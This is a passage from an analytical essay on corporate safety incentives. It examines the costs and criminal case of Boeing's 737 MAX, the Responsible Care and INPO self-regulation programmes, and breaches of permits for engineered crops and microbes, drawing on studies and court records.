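By January 2017 Southwest had ordered 200 MAX planes and held options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million in discounts to that one airline. The payments in Boeing's two agreements with the Justice Department alone are about nine times the higher figure. The amounts below come from AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) and Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

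| Payment | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Compensation to airlines | $1.77 billion | none |
| Fund for victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Boeing's own safety and compliance work | none specified | $455 million |
| Total | about $2.51 billion | about $1.14 billion |

The grounding itself cost much more. In January 2020, with the MAX still out of service, Boeing told investors it expected the cost to exceed $18 billion. That estimate included compensation to airlines, so it overlaps with the 2021 agreement.

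In the deterrence condition, risking an $18 billion loss for a $391 million gain is worthwhile only if the chance of the loss is below about 2%. The true gain was larger, because cheap training made the MAX attractive to every airline that already flew 737s. If the gain was five times as large, the break-even chance rises to about 11%, which is still far below the risk implied by the FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes.

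The $7 billion that Boeing saved by not designing a new plane doesn't belong in this sum, because Boeing could have made the MAX safer and still saved most of that money. Its corrected version of MCAS uses both sensors and does not activate repeatedly, and in January 2020 the company itself recommended simulator training. It could have taken these steps before the crashes.

### Why a company with so much to lose took the risk

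Boeing acted this way partly because delay had an immediate cost, while a crash seemed remote. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to mark the programme's milestones. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the plane's electronics to save money. A year later managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a computer-based check on airspeed, partly because it might have led to simulator training. When some airlines asked for such training anyway, Forkner argued against it and talked at least one out of it. "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$," he wrote to a colleague in December 2017.

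Lack of money is a poor explanation. The economist William Lazonick calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019, and he suggests that these payments may have left too little for testing. But a company that could pay shareholders $60 billion could also have afforded a second sensor, so the figures are better evidence of Boeing's priorities than of a tight budget.

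Knowledge of the danger was also divided among different people. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the 2016 redesign but told the committee that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react. No engineers reported to him directly, although he signed off on their key decisions. His account served his interests, and the committee could not directly verify what he had known. But if it is true, he approved the design without knowing the facts that made it dangerous, and the people who did know them had less authority.

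A company in that position can believe there is almost no risk without anyone making a cynical calculation. Even an $18 billion loss has little effect on a decision if managers believe it is very unlikely, and a larger penalty would not correct that belief.

The managers also had little reason to expect that they would bear the loss personally. After the MAX's first flight in 2016, Boeing rewarded Teal with restricted stock options for keeping to schedule. By the time of the Lion Air crash, he and the programme's general manager had moved to other posts at Boeing, and Forkner had left for Southwest. Prosecutors later charged Forkner with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. This explanation is partly conjecture. Stock gives its holder some reason to care about the company's future, and the committee's findings do not show that anyone expected a crash and counted on having changed jobs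 before it happened.

Ignorance explains much less of Boeing's conduct after the Lion Air crash in October 2018. Boeing then knew that a faulty sensor could set off MCAS and that a crew had failed to recover, yet it continued to press for minimal training. Investors did not force it to change course, and its shares rose from $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash to $440 nine days before the Ethiopian one. Schmalensee's argument that long-run value requires a company to avoid harm correctly described Boeing's interests but not its behavior. The prospect of large losses to the firm encourages care only if the people making the decision know about the danger and have a personal reason to act on it.

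### In defence of delegation

Flying became much safer in the two decades before the crashes, as the House committee acknowledges, and the FAA relied on delegation throughout. Defenders of delegation add that no regulator could do all the work itself. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on a travel blog, puts the FAA's certification engineers at about 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more. It gives no source for these numbers, but Boeing clearly has far more engineers, and the people who build a new plane know it best.

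Flying can be very safe under delegation, but the safety record doesn't show that delegation caused the improvement. Aircraft, navigation and pilot training improved over the same years, and airlines adopted voluntary safety programmes. The shortage of engineers is a stronger argument for delegation, but it supports delegating routine checks more than letting a manufacturer decide how to present a novel system whose training costs could hurt its sales.

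Government inspection has its own limits. In November 2019 the FAA took back the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for every new MAX. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight over Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that the plane had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that hold the panel in place. FAA staff were responsible for that plane's final certificate, but an inspection at the end of production cannot easily reveal bolts missing behind a finished cabin wall.

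### The 2020 law and its limits

Congress directly addressed the failures over MCAS in December 2020, when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can alter a plane's flight path without a pilot's command, and about how that system can fail. The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. It must also approve each person who does delegated work, and it can fine a company whose managers interfere with them.

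Another provision barred the FAA from approving new airliner designs after 2022 unless they had a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings. The 737 is Boeing's only commercial line without one. By the deadline, Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10. Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

The ban on interference did not end the problem either. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included interfering with safety officials' independence and others connected with the door plug. A fine of that size is trivial compared with losses of $18 billion, though its purpose is to catch misconduct before a crash.

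### Where the case stands in 2026

The criminal case ended without a conviction. The 2021 agreement spared Boeing a trial on the condition that it reform. In May 2024, four months after the door plug failed, the Justice Department decided the company had violated that agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). In 2025 the department dropped its demand for a plea and negotiated the second agreement instead. Prosecutors said a trial risked an acquittal.

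O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, saying he had no power to refuse, even though the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for some of the families, argues in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that if Boeing had been honest with the FAA, pilots would have received training that prevented both crashes. He is an advocate, but the ten-second test and the recovery of the earlier Lion Air flight make the claim plausible.

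Civil juries have awarded far more for each death than the settlements with prosecutors provided. The two victims' funds come to about $2.7 million for each person killed. Most families settled with Boeing privately, but juries awarded $28.45 million in November 2025, $49.5 million in May 2026 and $29 million in August, according to the Romanian news report *Decizie istorică în instanță*. After the August verdict, only two lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash remained. In July 2026 an appeals court ruled that shareholders suing Boeing over its alleged concealment had not met the standard for suing as a class, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

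Boeing has regained the right to certify its finished planes. The FAA renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years in May 2025, and from that September Boeing and the agency issued certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 planes in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) stated that its inspections and Boeing's produced comparable findings over eight months. Since 20 July 2026 Boeing has issued all of these certificates, while the FAA continues to audit its factories.

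The alternating weeks provided better evidence than the FAA had in 2023, when it first tried to return this authority. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the earlier attempt had no objective criteria and, for the 787, relied on only three inspections. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing results and may have been more careful because of it. The trial also tested only whether finished planes matched their approved design. The approved design of the two MAX planes that crashed included MCAS, so checking that they matched it would not have prevented the crashes.

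## Chemical makers and nuclear operators, two industries that policed themselves

At Boeing, company staff checked planes against government rules. Self-regulation goes further, because the industry also writes the rules and enforces them on its own members. Two American industries adopted it after disasters. Nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Chemical makers adopted a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Researchers have found no sign that Responsible Care cut its members' pollution, but INPO probably made reactors safer.

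### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal. The reaction heated the tank until about 40 tonnes of gas escaped over the city. The refrigeration unit meant to keep the tank cool was off, the flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber failed to neutralise the gas. Union Carbide, the American parent company, has blamed sabotage for the water, but sabotage would not explain the state of the safety equipment. Official counts range from about 3,800 to 5,300 deaths. Campaigners, who also count people who died of their injuries years later, put the toll at 15,000 to more than 20,000.

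Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the plant, but argued that the subsidiary had operated independently. A US court sent the victims' claims to India, and in 1989 Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million. That would be less than $90,000 per death at the higher official count, even with nothing for the hundreds of thousands of people injured.

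Other chemical companies suffered too. From 1980 to 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and in polls most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash, a researcher on industry codes, observed that trade associations police their members' environmental practices only where the public thinks their industry is unsafe or untrustworthy, and gave the chemical industry as an example.

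### A programme without penalties

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and required its roughly 180 member firms to take part. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The American programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

The codes told companies which procedures to have but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a firm could satisfy the code on pollution prevention by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the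 codes, but it had never done so.

DuPont was a member. Under the fourth principle, companies were supposed to report health and environmental hazards promptly to officials and the public, but DuPont kept its PFOA findings secret throughout the 1990s.

Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective-action problems in the programme, since each company could enjoy the industry's better reputation and leave the expense to others. King and Lenox added that membership could hide bad companies by making them look the same as good ones. Other scholars thought the programme might work without penalties, through embarrassment before fellow executives, new norms and shared know-how. King and Lenox tested which side was right.

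### Did members pollute less?

They used the Toxic Release Inventory, the emissions reports that US factories must file with EPA. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms belonged to the programme. For each plant and year they added up the releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity:

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₂₄₆e₂₄₆

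Here e is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released, and w is one divided by the smallest spill, in pounds, that a company must report. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the most toxic chemicals counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated what each plant would normally emit in a given year for its size and line of business. A plant's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus this estimate, on a standardised scale.

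Firms with high relative emissions were more likely to join. After joining, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where firms' annual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4.

The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but that progress was happening anyway and is easily mistaken for an effect of the programme. After 1990, the average non-member's yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by less than two.

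The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, the gap was no longer significant, though this test relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. And the inventory did not then list PFOA, so it left out the worst pollutant DuPont was releasing at Washington Works.

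*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt more directly with the problem that dirtier firms chose to join. It covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. The researchers separated the effect of joining from the kind of firm that joined by using factors that affected membership, such as whether a firm had belonged to the association before the programme existed. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by 4% a year on average, so the increase was equivalent to about four years of cuts.

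The same two economists found that the programme did much better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave 0.66. Both estimates favour the programme, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. One plausible reason for the better result on accidents is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while routine emissions do neither. Companies therefore already had an interest in preventing accidents, and Responsible Care may have helped them do it.

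### Adding outside auditors

When Lenox presented further findings in 2002, the programme's defenders replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member also had to be certified by independent auditors. This removed one of the main weaknesses critics had identified, and two later studies tested whether it helped.

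*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical makers before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

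These results do not rule out a small benefit. But the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its own goals, and a company can have an excellent system with undemanding goals. By then, government rules also covered most of what was in the original codes, so non-members had to do much of it anyway.

### How INPO works

INPO sends a team to each US nuclear plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch the operators at work, interview them and go through maintenance records. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives when they meet, so each executive's peers know if his or her plants are badly run. The grades also affect what a company pays the industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves.

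The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and can shut them down. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. A company that ignores its peers therefore risks losing its income.

The standard account is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), for which he interviewed well over a hundred people. He describes safety practices before Three Mile Island as appalling, and INPO as a powerful force in changing them. The title refers to the operators' belief after the accident that another like it at any plant could shut them all down.

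Suppose 50 companies each own a nuclear business worth $2 billion, and all would have to close after another serious accident. A safeguard at one plant costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of such an accident by one in a thousand. The plant's owner gains only $2 million a year from it, on average, and would rather not pay. The 50 companies together gain $100 million a year, so the other 49 have good reason to make the owner pay. The shared risk of closure does little by itself to make a careless company careful, but it gives the other companies a motive to inspect and punish it.

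Chemical companies shared a reputation, which is a weaker bond. No one expected the government to close every chemical plant after Bhopal. King and Lenox also noted that a trade association can protect its industry's reputation by influencing public opinion without reducing pollution.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because the government tightened its rules at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the accident with more regulation and tougher enforcement. There is also some statistical evidence that the regulator contributed. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events, after controlling for many other differences. Rees's interviews are good evidence of how INPO put pressure on companies, but they can't separate its effect from the NRC's.

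### Reactors under new owners

One simple argument against trusting companies is that a stronger profit motive will make a dangerous plant less safe. The US in effect tested this when it opened electricity markets to competition. Until the late 1990s, utilities owned all the country's power reactors, and state regulators set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. Over the next few years, utilities transferred 48 of the 103 reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices.

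*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change over the same period at reactors that stayed under price regulation. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected all reactors alike. The safety measures included unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and workers' radiation exposure.

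On these measures, safety improved at the transferred reactors. Unsafe events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but they pointed the same way in several versions of the analysis. The plants also produced much more electricity after the transfers, which one might have expected to cause more safety problems.

Hausman suggests that the new owners had more to lose from a shutdown. A hypothetical 1,000-megawatt reactor that earns $30 above its running costs on each megawatt-hour loses $720,000 each day it is shut down. Under the old system, customers might have covered part of that loss. As a deterrent, the penalty for poor maintenance was now large, likely and immediate, whereas DuPont's penalties came after 21 and 33 years.

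Lei and Tsai (2019) challenged the size of the improvement in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and method, they found a much smaller and less statistically significant effect on unplanned reactor shutdowns. The effect was not significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a comment in reply. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their results don't support the prediction that the new owners would cut corners on safety.

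Hausman's study is therefore evidence against the simple form of the argument. It is much weaker evidence about light regulation, because the states deregulated only the price of electricity, and the NRC kept its powers over safety. It also doesn't compare profit-seeking owners with charitable ones, since most of the utilities had shareholders too. Hausman stresses that her explanation depends on a strong regulator able to close unsafe plants, and that an owner about to retire a plant might skimp on repairs.

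### The accident too large to pay for

Her most important caveat is that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. Fires and malfunctions are only a rough guide to it, and owners' incentives are different when it comes to catastrophes. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Beyond that cap, owners are like a judgment-proof firm, except that the law protects them rather than bankruptcy.

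The act also makes reactor owners share the cost of insuring against one another's accidents. If all owners pay the same amount, being careful doesn't lower an owner's payment. *Preparing for the Improbable*, a 1987 paper by Dubin and Rothwell, argued that equal payments were a mistake and that charging more for riskier reactors would make them safer.

The theory of judgment-proof firms predicts that such owners will neglect equipment that limits how far an accident spreads. One example is a filter for the gas that operators vent when pressure builds up around a damaged reactor. According to Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation*, European regulators began requiring these filters after Three Mile Island, but American and Japanese regulators did not, and the US industry thought them too expensive. In 2011, three reactors at Fukushima, Japan, released unfiltered gas that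 forced about 100,000 people to move away for years. NRC staff then recommended filters, at an estimated $15 million to $20 million per reactor, but the commissioners did not require them. INPO's members and their regulator were both less cautious about filters than the Europeans.

The regulator has failed in other ways. In late 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay a shutdown until February 2002. The shutdown was meant to allow an inspection for leaks on top of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the fuel. Acid had eaten almost all the way through the vessel's lid, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed in time. Lyman (2009) calls the incident the most severe near miss of recent years.

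### Voluntary reporting in aviation

Aviation relies on a different kind of voluntary programme, in which people report mistakes before the mistakes cause an accident. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) describes how pilots and other staff can report incidents to a confidential database. NASA runs the main one in the US and removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. A pilot who misreads a confusing chart therefore has little reason to hide it, and others can learn that the chart is confusing.

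These reports supplement legal duties. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites European law, which requires certain occurrences to be reported. Voluntary reporting also works best for honest errors that people can admit without losing much. Admitting the result of Boeing's ten-second test could have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They argue that industry groups were key to improving safety in both, and that similar groups could use AI companies' expertise. Their choice of cases favours that conclusion. Both industries have powerful regulators and accidents that nobody can hide. They leave out the chemical industry, which had a voluntary programme without these advantages. They do address some recommendations to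 national regulators, so they are not proposing that industry groups work alone.

### Conditions for self-regulation to work

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Poor grades in front of peers, higher premiums, referral to the NRC |
| Visibility of each member's conduct | Companies assessed themselves | Teams from other plants inspect and grade |
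| Shared fate | A common reputation | One accident could close every plant |
| Regulator in reserve | EPA enforced the law but did not back the codes | The NRC can shut a plant |

The two programmes differ in every row of the table, so comparing them cannot show which condition mattered most. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, add that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that government regulation limited competition between them. The limit on competition probably matters less than it seems, because Hausman found no loss of safety when competition began.

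Making companies easier to observe is not enough unless someone can act on the information. Outside auditors made Responsible Care's members somewhat easier to observe but had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. Similarly, Bizet (2017) found that closer local monitoring of French nuclear plants made managers follow the reporting rules better but did not make them take more care over safety. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation.

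A government regulator that can step in is probably the hardest condition to replace. Competition law limits how far companies can punish one another, and members of an association may hesitate to penalise a customer or an ally. INPO's strongest sanction was to refer a stubborn company to a government agency that could close its plant, so it is a poor example for anyone who wants self-regulation instead of government regulation.

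A sense of shared fate is hard to create before an accident. Nuclear operators were just as exposed to one another's mistakes before 1979, but they founded INPO only after an accident frightened them. They were lucky that the accident was Three Mile Island, which, as Dubin and Rothwell note, showed that a meltdown could cost the reactor's owner more than it cost the public. The chemical industry's warning came from Bhopal, where a gas leak killed thousands of people.

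## Engineered crops and microbes released outside their permits

Biologists began to police themselves before any disaster, whereas nuclear operators and chemical makers organised to do so only after one. In 1974, soon after researchers learned to splice genes from one organism into another, leading scientists asked their colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that work could resume if the containment matched the danger of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US biomedical research, issued guidelines based on that principle in 1976.

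Most of the scientists at Asilomar were academics with no product to sell, and the NIH guidelines suited laboratories like theirs. The guidelines are still a condition of NIH funding (NIH, 2026), so they bind the institutions NIH supports, but private firms could choose whether to follow them. Each institution set up a committee to review its own experiments. GAO's *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), an audit for Congress, found that members with genetic engineering backgrounds dominated these committees.

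Firms that wanted to test engineered organisms outdoors or sell them faced binding rules. According to GAO's *Managing the Risks of Field Testing Genetically Engineered Organisms* (1988), no law dealt specifically with these organisms, so agencies applied older laws based on each product's intended use. EPA handled microbes and crops that worked as pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) handled most other plants. The four cases below violated those rules, not the NIH guidelines.

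### Bacteria on a roof

Advanced Genetic Sciences was a small company in Oakland, California. Its product, Frostban, was a spray of bacteria meant to protect crops from frost. The natural bacteria make a protein that helps ice crystals form on plants, and the company had deleted the gene for it.

From October 1984, EPA required companies to notify it before any outdoor test of such microbes. In February 1985, the company injected Frostban into trees on the roof of its building to see whether it would harm them, without notifying EPA. It used the results to apply for a permit to spray strawberry plants, which EPA granted that November. EPA thought the tree tests had taken place indoors, according to the Los Angeles Times article *EPA Will Probe Test of Bacteria Created in Lab*. EPA began investigating in early 1986, and the company admitted what it had done.

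EPA suspended the permit and proposed a $20,000 fine. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules* reported that EPA accused the company of having "knowingly falsified" its application by leaving out that one tree had developed a canker. EPA later reduced the charge to inadequate reporting, dropped the claim that the bacteria had caused disease, and cut the fine to $13,000. By September 1986 the company had repeated the tests indoors, and EPA again allowed it to test outdoors.

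The company's research director told Congress that his staff had not considered the injections a field test, because the trees would contain the bacteria. An EPA spokesman pointed out that insects or birds could have carried bacteria away in the sap around the wounds. The company's explanation may have been sincere, but the company had interpreted an ambiguous rule in its own favour without asking the regulator.

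Another biotechnology company under the same system asked federal agencies to help design its field experiments and held town meetings near the sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*. Advanced Genetic Sciences, by contrast, had not consulted local officials in Monterey County, who blocked its strawberry test. It eventually sprayed a plot elsewhere in California in April 1987, and the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Testing the Future* reports that no problems had appeared by the end of the test.

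### StarLink maize in food

StarLink was a maize variety from Aventis CropScience that made its own insecticide, a protein called Cry9c. EPA licensed it for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food, because Cry9c resembled known food allergens in several ways. Complying with the licence meant keeping StarLink separate from other maize, but the grain trade routinely mixes maize after harvest.

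The separation failed. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory it hired had found StarLink in taco shells, and food companies began recalling products. Aventis gave up its licence the next month. It paid farmers a premium to buy back contaminated maize, according to Environmental Defense, a campaign group. Aventis later joined a settlement of about $110 million with farmers who had not planted StarLink but whose crops had lost value.

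EPA shares the blame for StarLink. Its licence relied on thousands of farmers and grain handlers to separate crops that look the same, and outsiders discovered the failure before EPA or Aventis told the public.

### ProdiGene's drug-producing maize

ProdiGene, a small Texas company, grew maize that it had modified to produce pharmaceutical compounds. Its USDA permits required it to watch for volunteers, meaning plants that sprout from seed left by an earlier crop, and to report within 24 hours any that had tassels. Tassels release pollen, which can fertilise ordinary maize nearby.

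In 2002 USDA inspectors found maize that had regrown from earlier tests at two of ProdiGene's former test sites, which had since been planted with soybeans. At the Iowa site, regulators ordered 155 acres of surrounding maize destroyed, according to BioCentury's *More pharming violations reported* (2002). At the Nebraska site, USDA told ProdiGene to remove the regrown maize, but the soybeans were harvested with maize still standing among them. The harvest was taken to a storage facility and mixed with about 500,000 bushels of other soybeans. USDA stopped the shipment and destroyed all the soybeans.

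ProdiGene agreed, without admitting fault, to pay a $250,000 penalty and to reimburse USDA the roughly $3 million cost of buying and destroying the soybeans. The law allowed a fine of twice the value of the damaged crops, and CropChoice (2002) valued the Nebraska crop at $2.7 million. The consumer group CSPI complained in *USDA gives biotech violator kid gloves treatment* that ProdiGene would not have to start paying until 2004 and would owe no interest.

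A month before the news broke, ProdiGene had joined about a dozen companies in a voluntary pledge not to grow drug-producing maize in states where it could contaminate food crops. The pledge came too late to affect the 2002 harvest. The government's penalty did not prevent further lapses either. In 2004 inspectors found volunteer plants flowering near another of the company's test plots, along with oats from the buffer zone that someone had baled for animal feed. ProdiGene settled that case in 2007 by paying another penalty and agreeing never again to apply for a permit to introduce engineered organisms.

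### Bayer's LibertyLink rice

In August 2006 USDA announced that traces of LLRICE601, an experimental rice from Bayer CropScience, had turned up in a commercial variety of long-grain rice. Bayer itself had reported the discovery to USDA. LLRICE601 belonged to the company's LibertyLink line, which can survive a weedkiller, and Bayer had no approval to sell LLRICE601. In early 2007 investigators found a second unapproved LibertyLink rice in another commercial variety.

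USDA never established how either rice got into the seed supply. It took no enforcement action against Bayer because it lacked evidence, according to *Noncompliance History*, a record kept by APHIS, the USDA branch that regulates engineered plants. USDA cleared LLRICE601 for unrestricted growing in November 2006, three months after the announcement. Members of the public had objected that the decision relied on less data than usual.

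Buyers were far less forgiving. European shops took American rice off their shelves and rice futures fell by nearly 14%, according to farmdoc daily's *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination*. Farmers claimed that the fall cost growers about $150 million within four days. They started suing in September 2006 and won six jury verdicts, according to Claims Journal's *Bayer Pays $750 Million to Settle Rice Contamination Cases* (2011). Bayer denied negligence but agreed in July 2011 to pay up to $750 million to about 11,000 farmers, in addition to earlier settlements.

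### Fines and losses

| Case | Who found the breach | Government penalty | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frostban, 1985 | EPA investigated and the company admitted it | $13,000 and a suspended permit | Repeated tests and delay |
| StarLink, 2000 | Campaign groups' laboratory | Aventis gave up its licence | Recalls, buying back maize, about $110 million to farmers |
| ProdiGene, 2002 | USDA inspectors | $250,000 | About $3 million to reimburse USDA |
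| LibertyLink rice, 2006 | Bayer reported it | None | Up to $750 million, plus earlier settlements |

Most fines for breaking permits were too small to deter anyone. APHIS records that Monsanto once paid $2,500 after planting four field tests without notifying the agency. If that were the only penalty, a firm would save money by skipping any precaution that cost more than $2,500, even if it was certain to be caught. If contamination could cost the firm $750 million, a precaution that lowers the chance of contamination by one in a thousand is worth $750,000.

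Private losses were larger because the harm was easy to see and trace. A laboratory can identify an engineered gene and the company that owns it, and losses appear in commodity prices within days. DuPont's neighbours needed decades and a huge health study to establish the harm and trace it to the company. In the ProdiGene case, the government imposed the main cost itself by billing the company for the soybeans before they could reach customers.

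But buyers punish what they dislike, which may not be what is most dangerous. This limit is clearest when a product has no buyers, as with an engineered grass that the Scotts Company was testing in Oregon. In 2003 wind carried seed heads beyond the test site, and the grass survived in the wild. APHIS also alleged that Scotts had broken field trial rules at sites in 19 states. Scotts paid a $500,000 penalty, the largest in APHIS's record of the period, and had to keep searching for the grass and removing it.

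### The search for harm to health

The most careful attempt to measure harm followed the StarLink recalls, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to investigate people who reported falling ill after eating maize products. CDC gave them questionnaires and obtained medical records. According to CDC's *Executive Summary*, 28 people had experienced apparent allergic reactions. Seventeen people who met the study's criteria gave blood, which FDA tested for IgE antibodies to Cry9c. IgE is the kind of antibody that causes immediate allergic reactions.

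The tests provided no evidence that Cry9c had caused the reactions. A University of Maryland laboratory found very similar patterns in the same samples. The test detected antibodies to cats, grass and peanuts in the control samples, but nobody had blood from a person known to be allergic to Cry9c, so the researchers could not confirm that it would detect that allergy. Some food allergies also occur without detectable IgE. CDC's *Summary and Recommendations* therefore did not completely rule out a link, and stressed the importance of testing engineered foods for allergic potential before people eat them.

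Rebecca Goldburg of Environmental Defense objected that the study covered only a few people who had asked for an assessment, and not those most likely to react, such as young children and food industry workers. In July 2001, a scientific panel advising the government said that StarLink had not been proven safe for food, and wanted a wider search for cases. The study is fairly good evidence that Cry9c did not cause these complaints, but weak evidence about the whole population, since 17 samples could easily miss an allergy that affects one person in ten thousand.

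Nobody has linked the LibertyLink rice to any illness, according to *Bayer to pay $750M in genetic rice settlement* (Nuss, 2011). USDA intercepted ProdiGene's soybeans before anyone ate them.

### Failed containment or needless rules

APHIS lists more than twenty containment failures since 1995, several involving the same companies. In 2014, engineered wheat was found at a Montana research station where the last trials had ended in 2003. The list cannot be used to calculate how often containment fails, because it omits trials that went well and any breaches that nobody noticed.

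Universities have also broken permit rules. North Carolina State University paid $1,250 for a trial without a current permit, and the University of Hawaii paid $500 for letting 15 engineered papaya plants grow against its permit conditions. Such lapses are therefore not limited to institutions that seek profit, though profit may make them more likely.

Defenders of the industry can reply that the escapes did no measurable harm to health. APHIS states that no adverse effects were reported from any incident on its list, although that leaves out the farmers' losses. A scientific panel concluded in 1989 that engineering alone does not make an organism dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *Genetically Engineered Organisms Not Dangerous, Science Panel Finds*). Excessive caution also slowed research. By 1985, court challenges had added two years and millions of dollars to research at Advanced Genetic Sciences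 and other firms (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

Both sides can be right, because expected harm depends on two separate quantities:

expected harm = probability of escape × average harm per escape

The record suggests that these particular products had a substantial chance of escaping but did little harm to health. Defenders can reasonably say that some of the rules were stricter than the danger required. But regulators could not have known that in advance, and the companies did not know it either. The regulators' reviews also helped determine which organisms companies could release at all. Aventis maintained that StarLink was safe to eat, and may have been right, but it had not persuaded the regulator before people ate it.

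### Organisms that spread and cause disease

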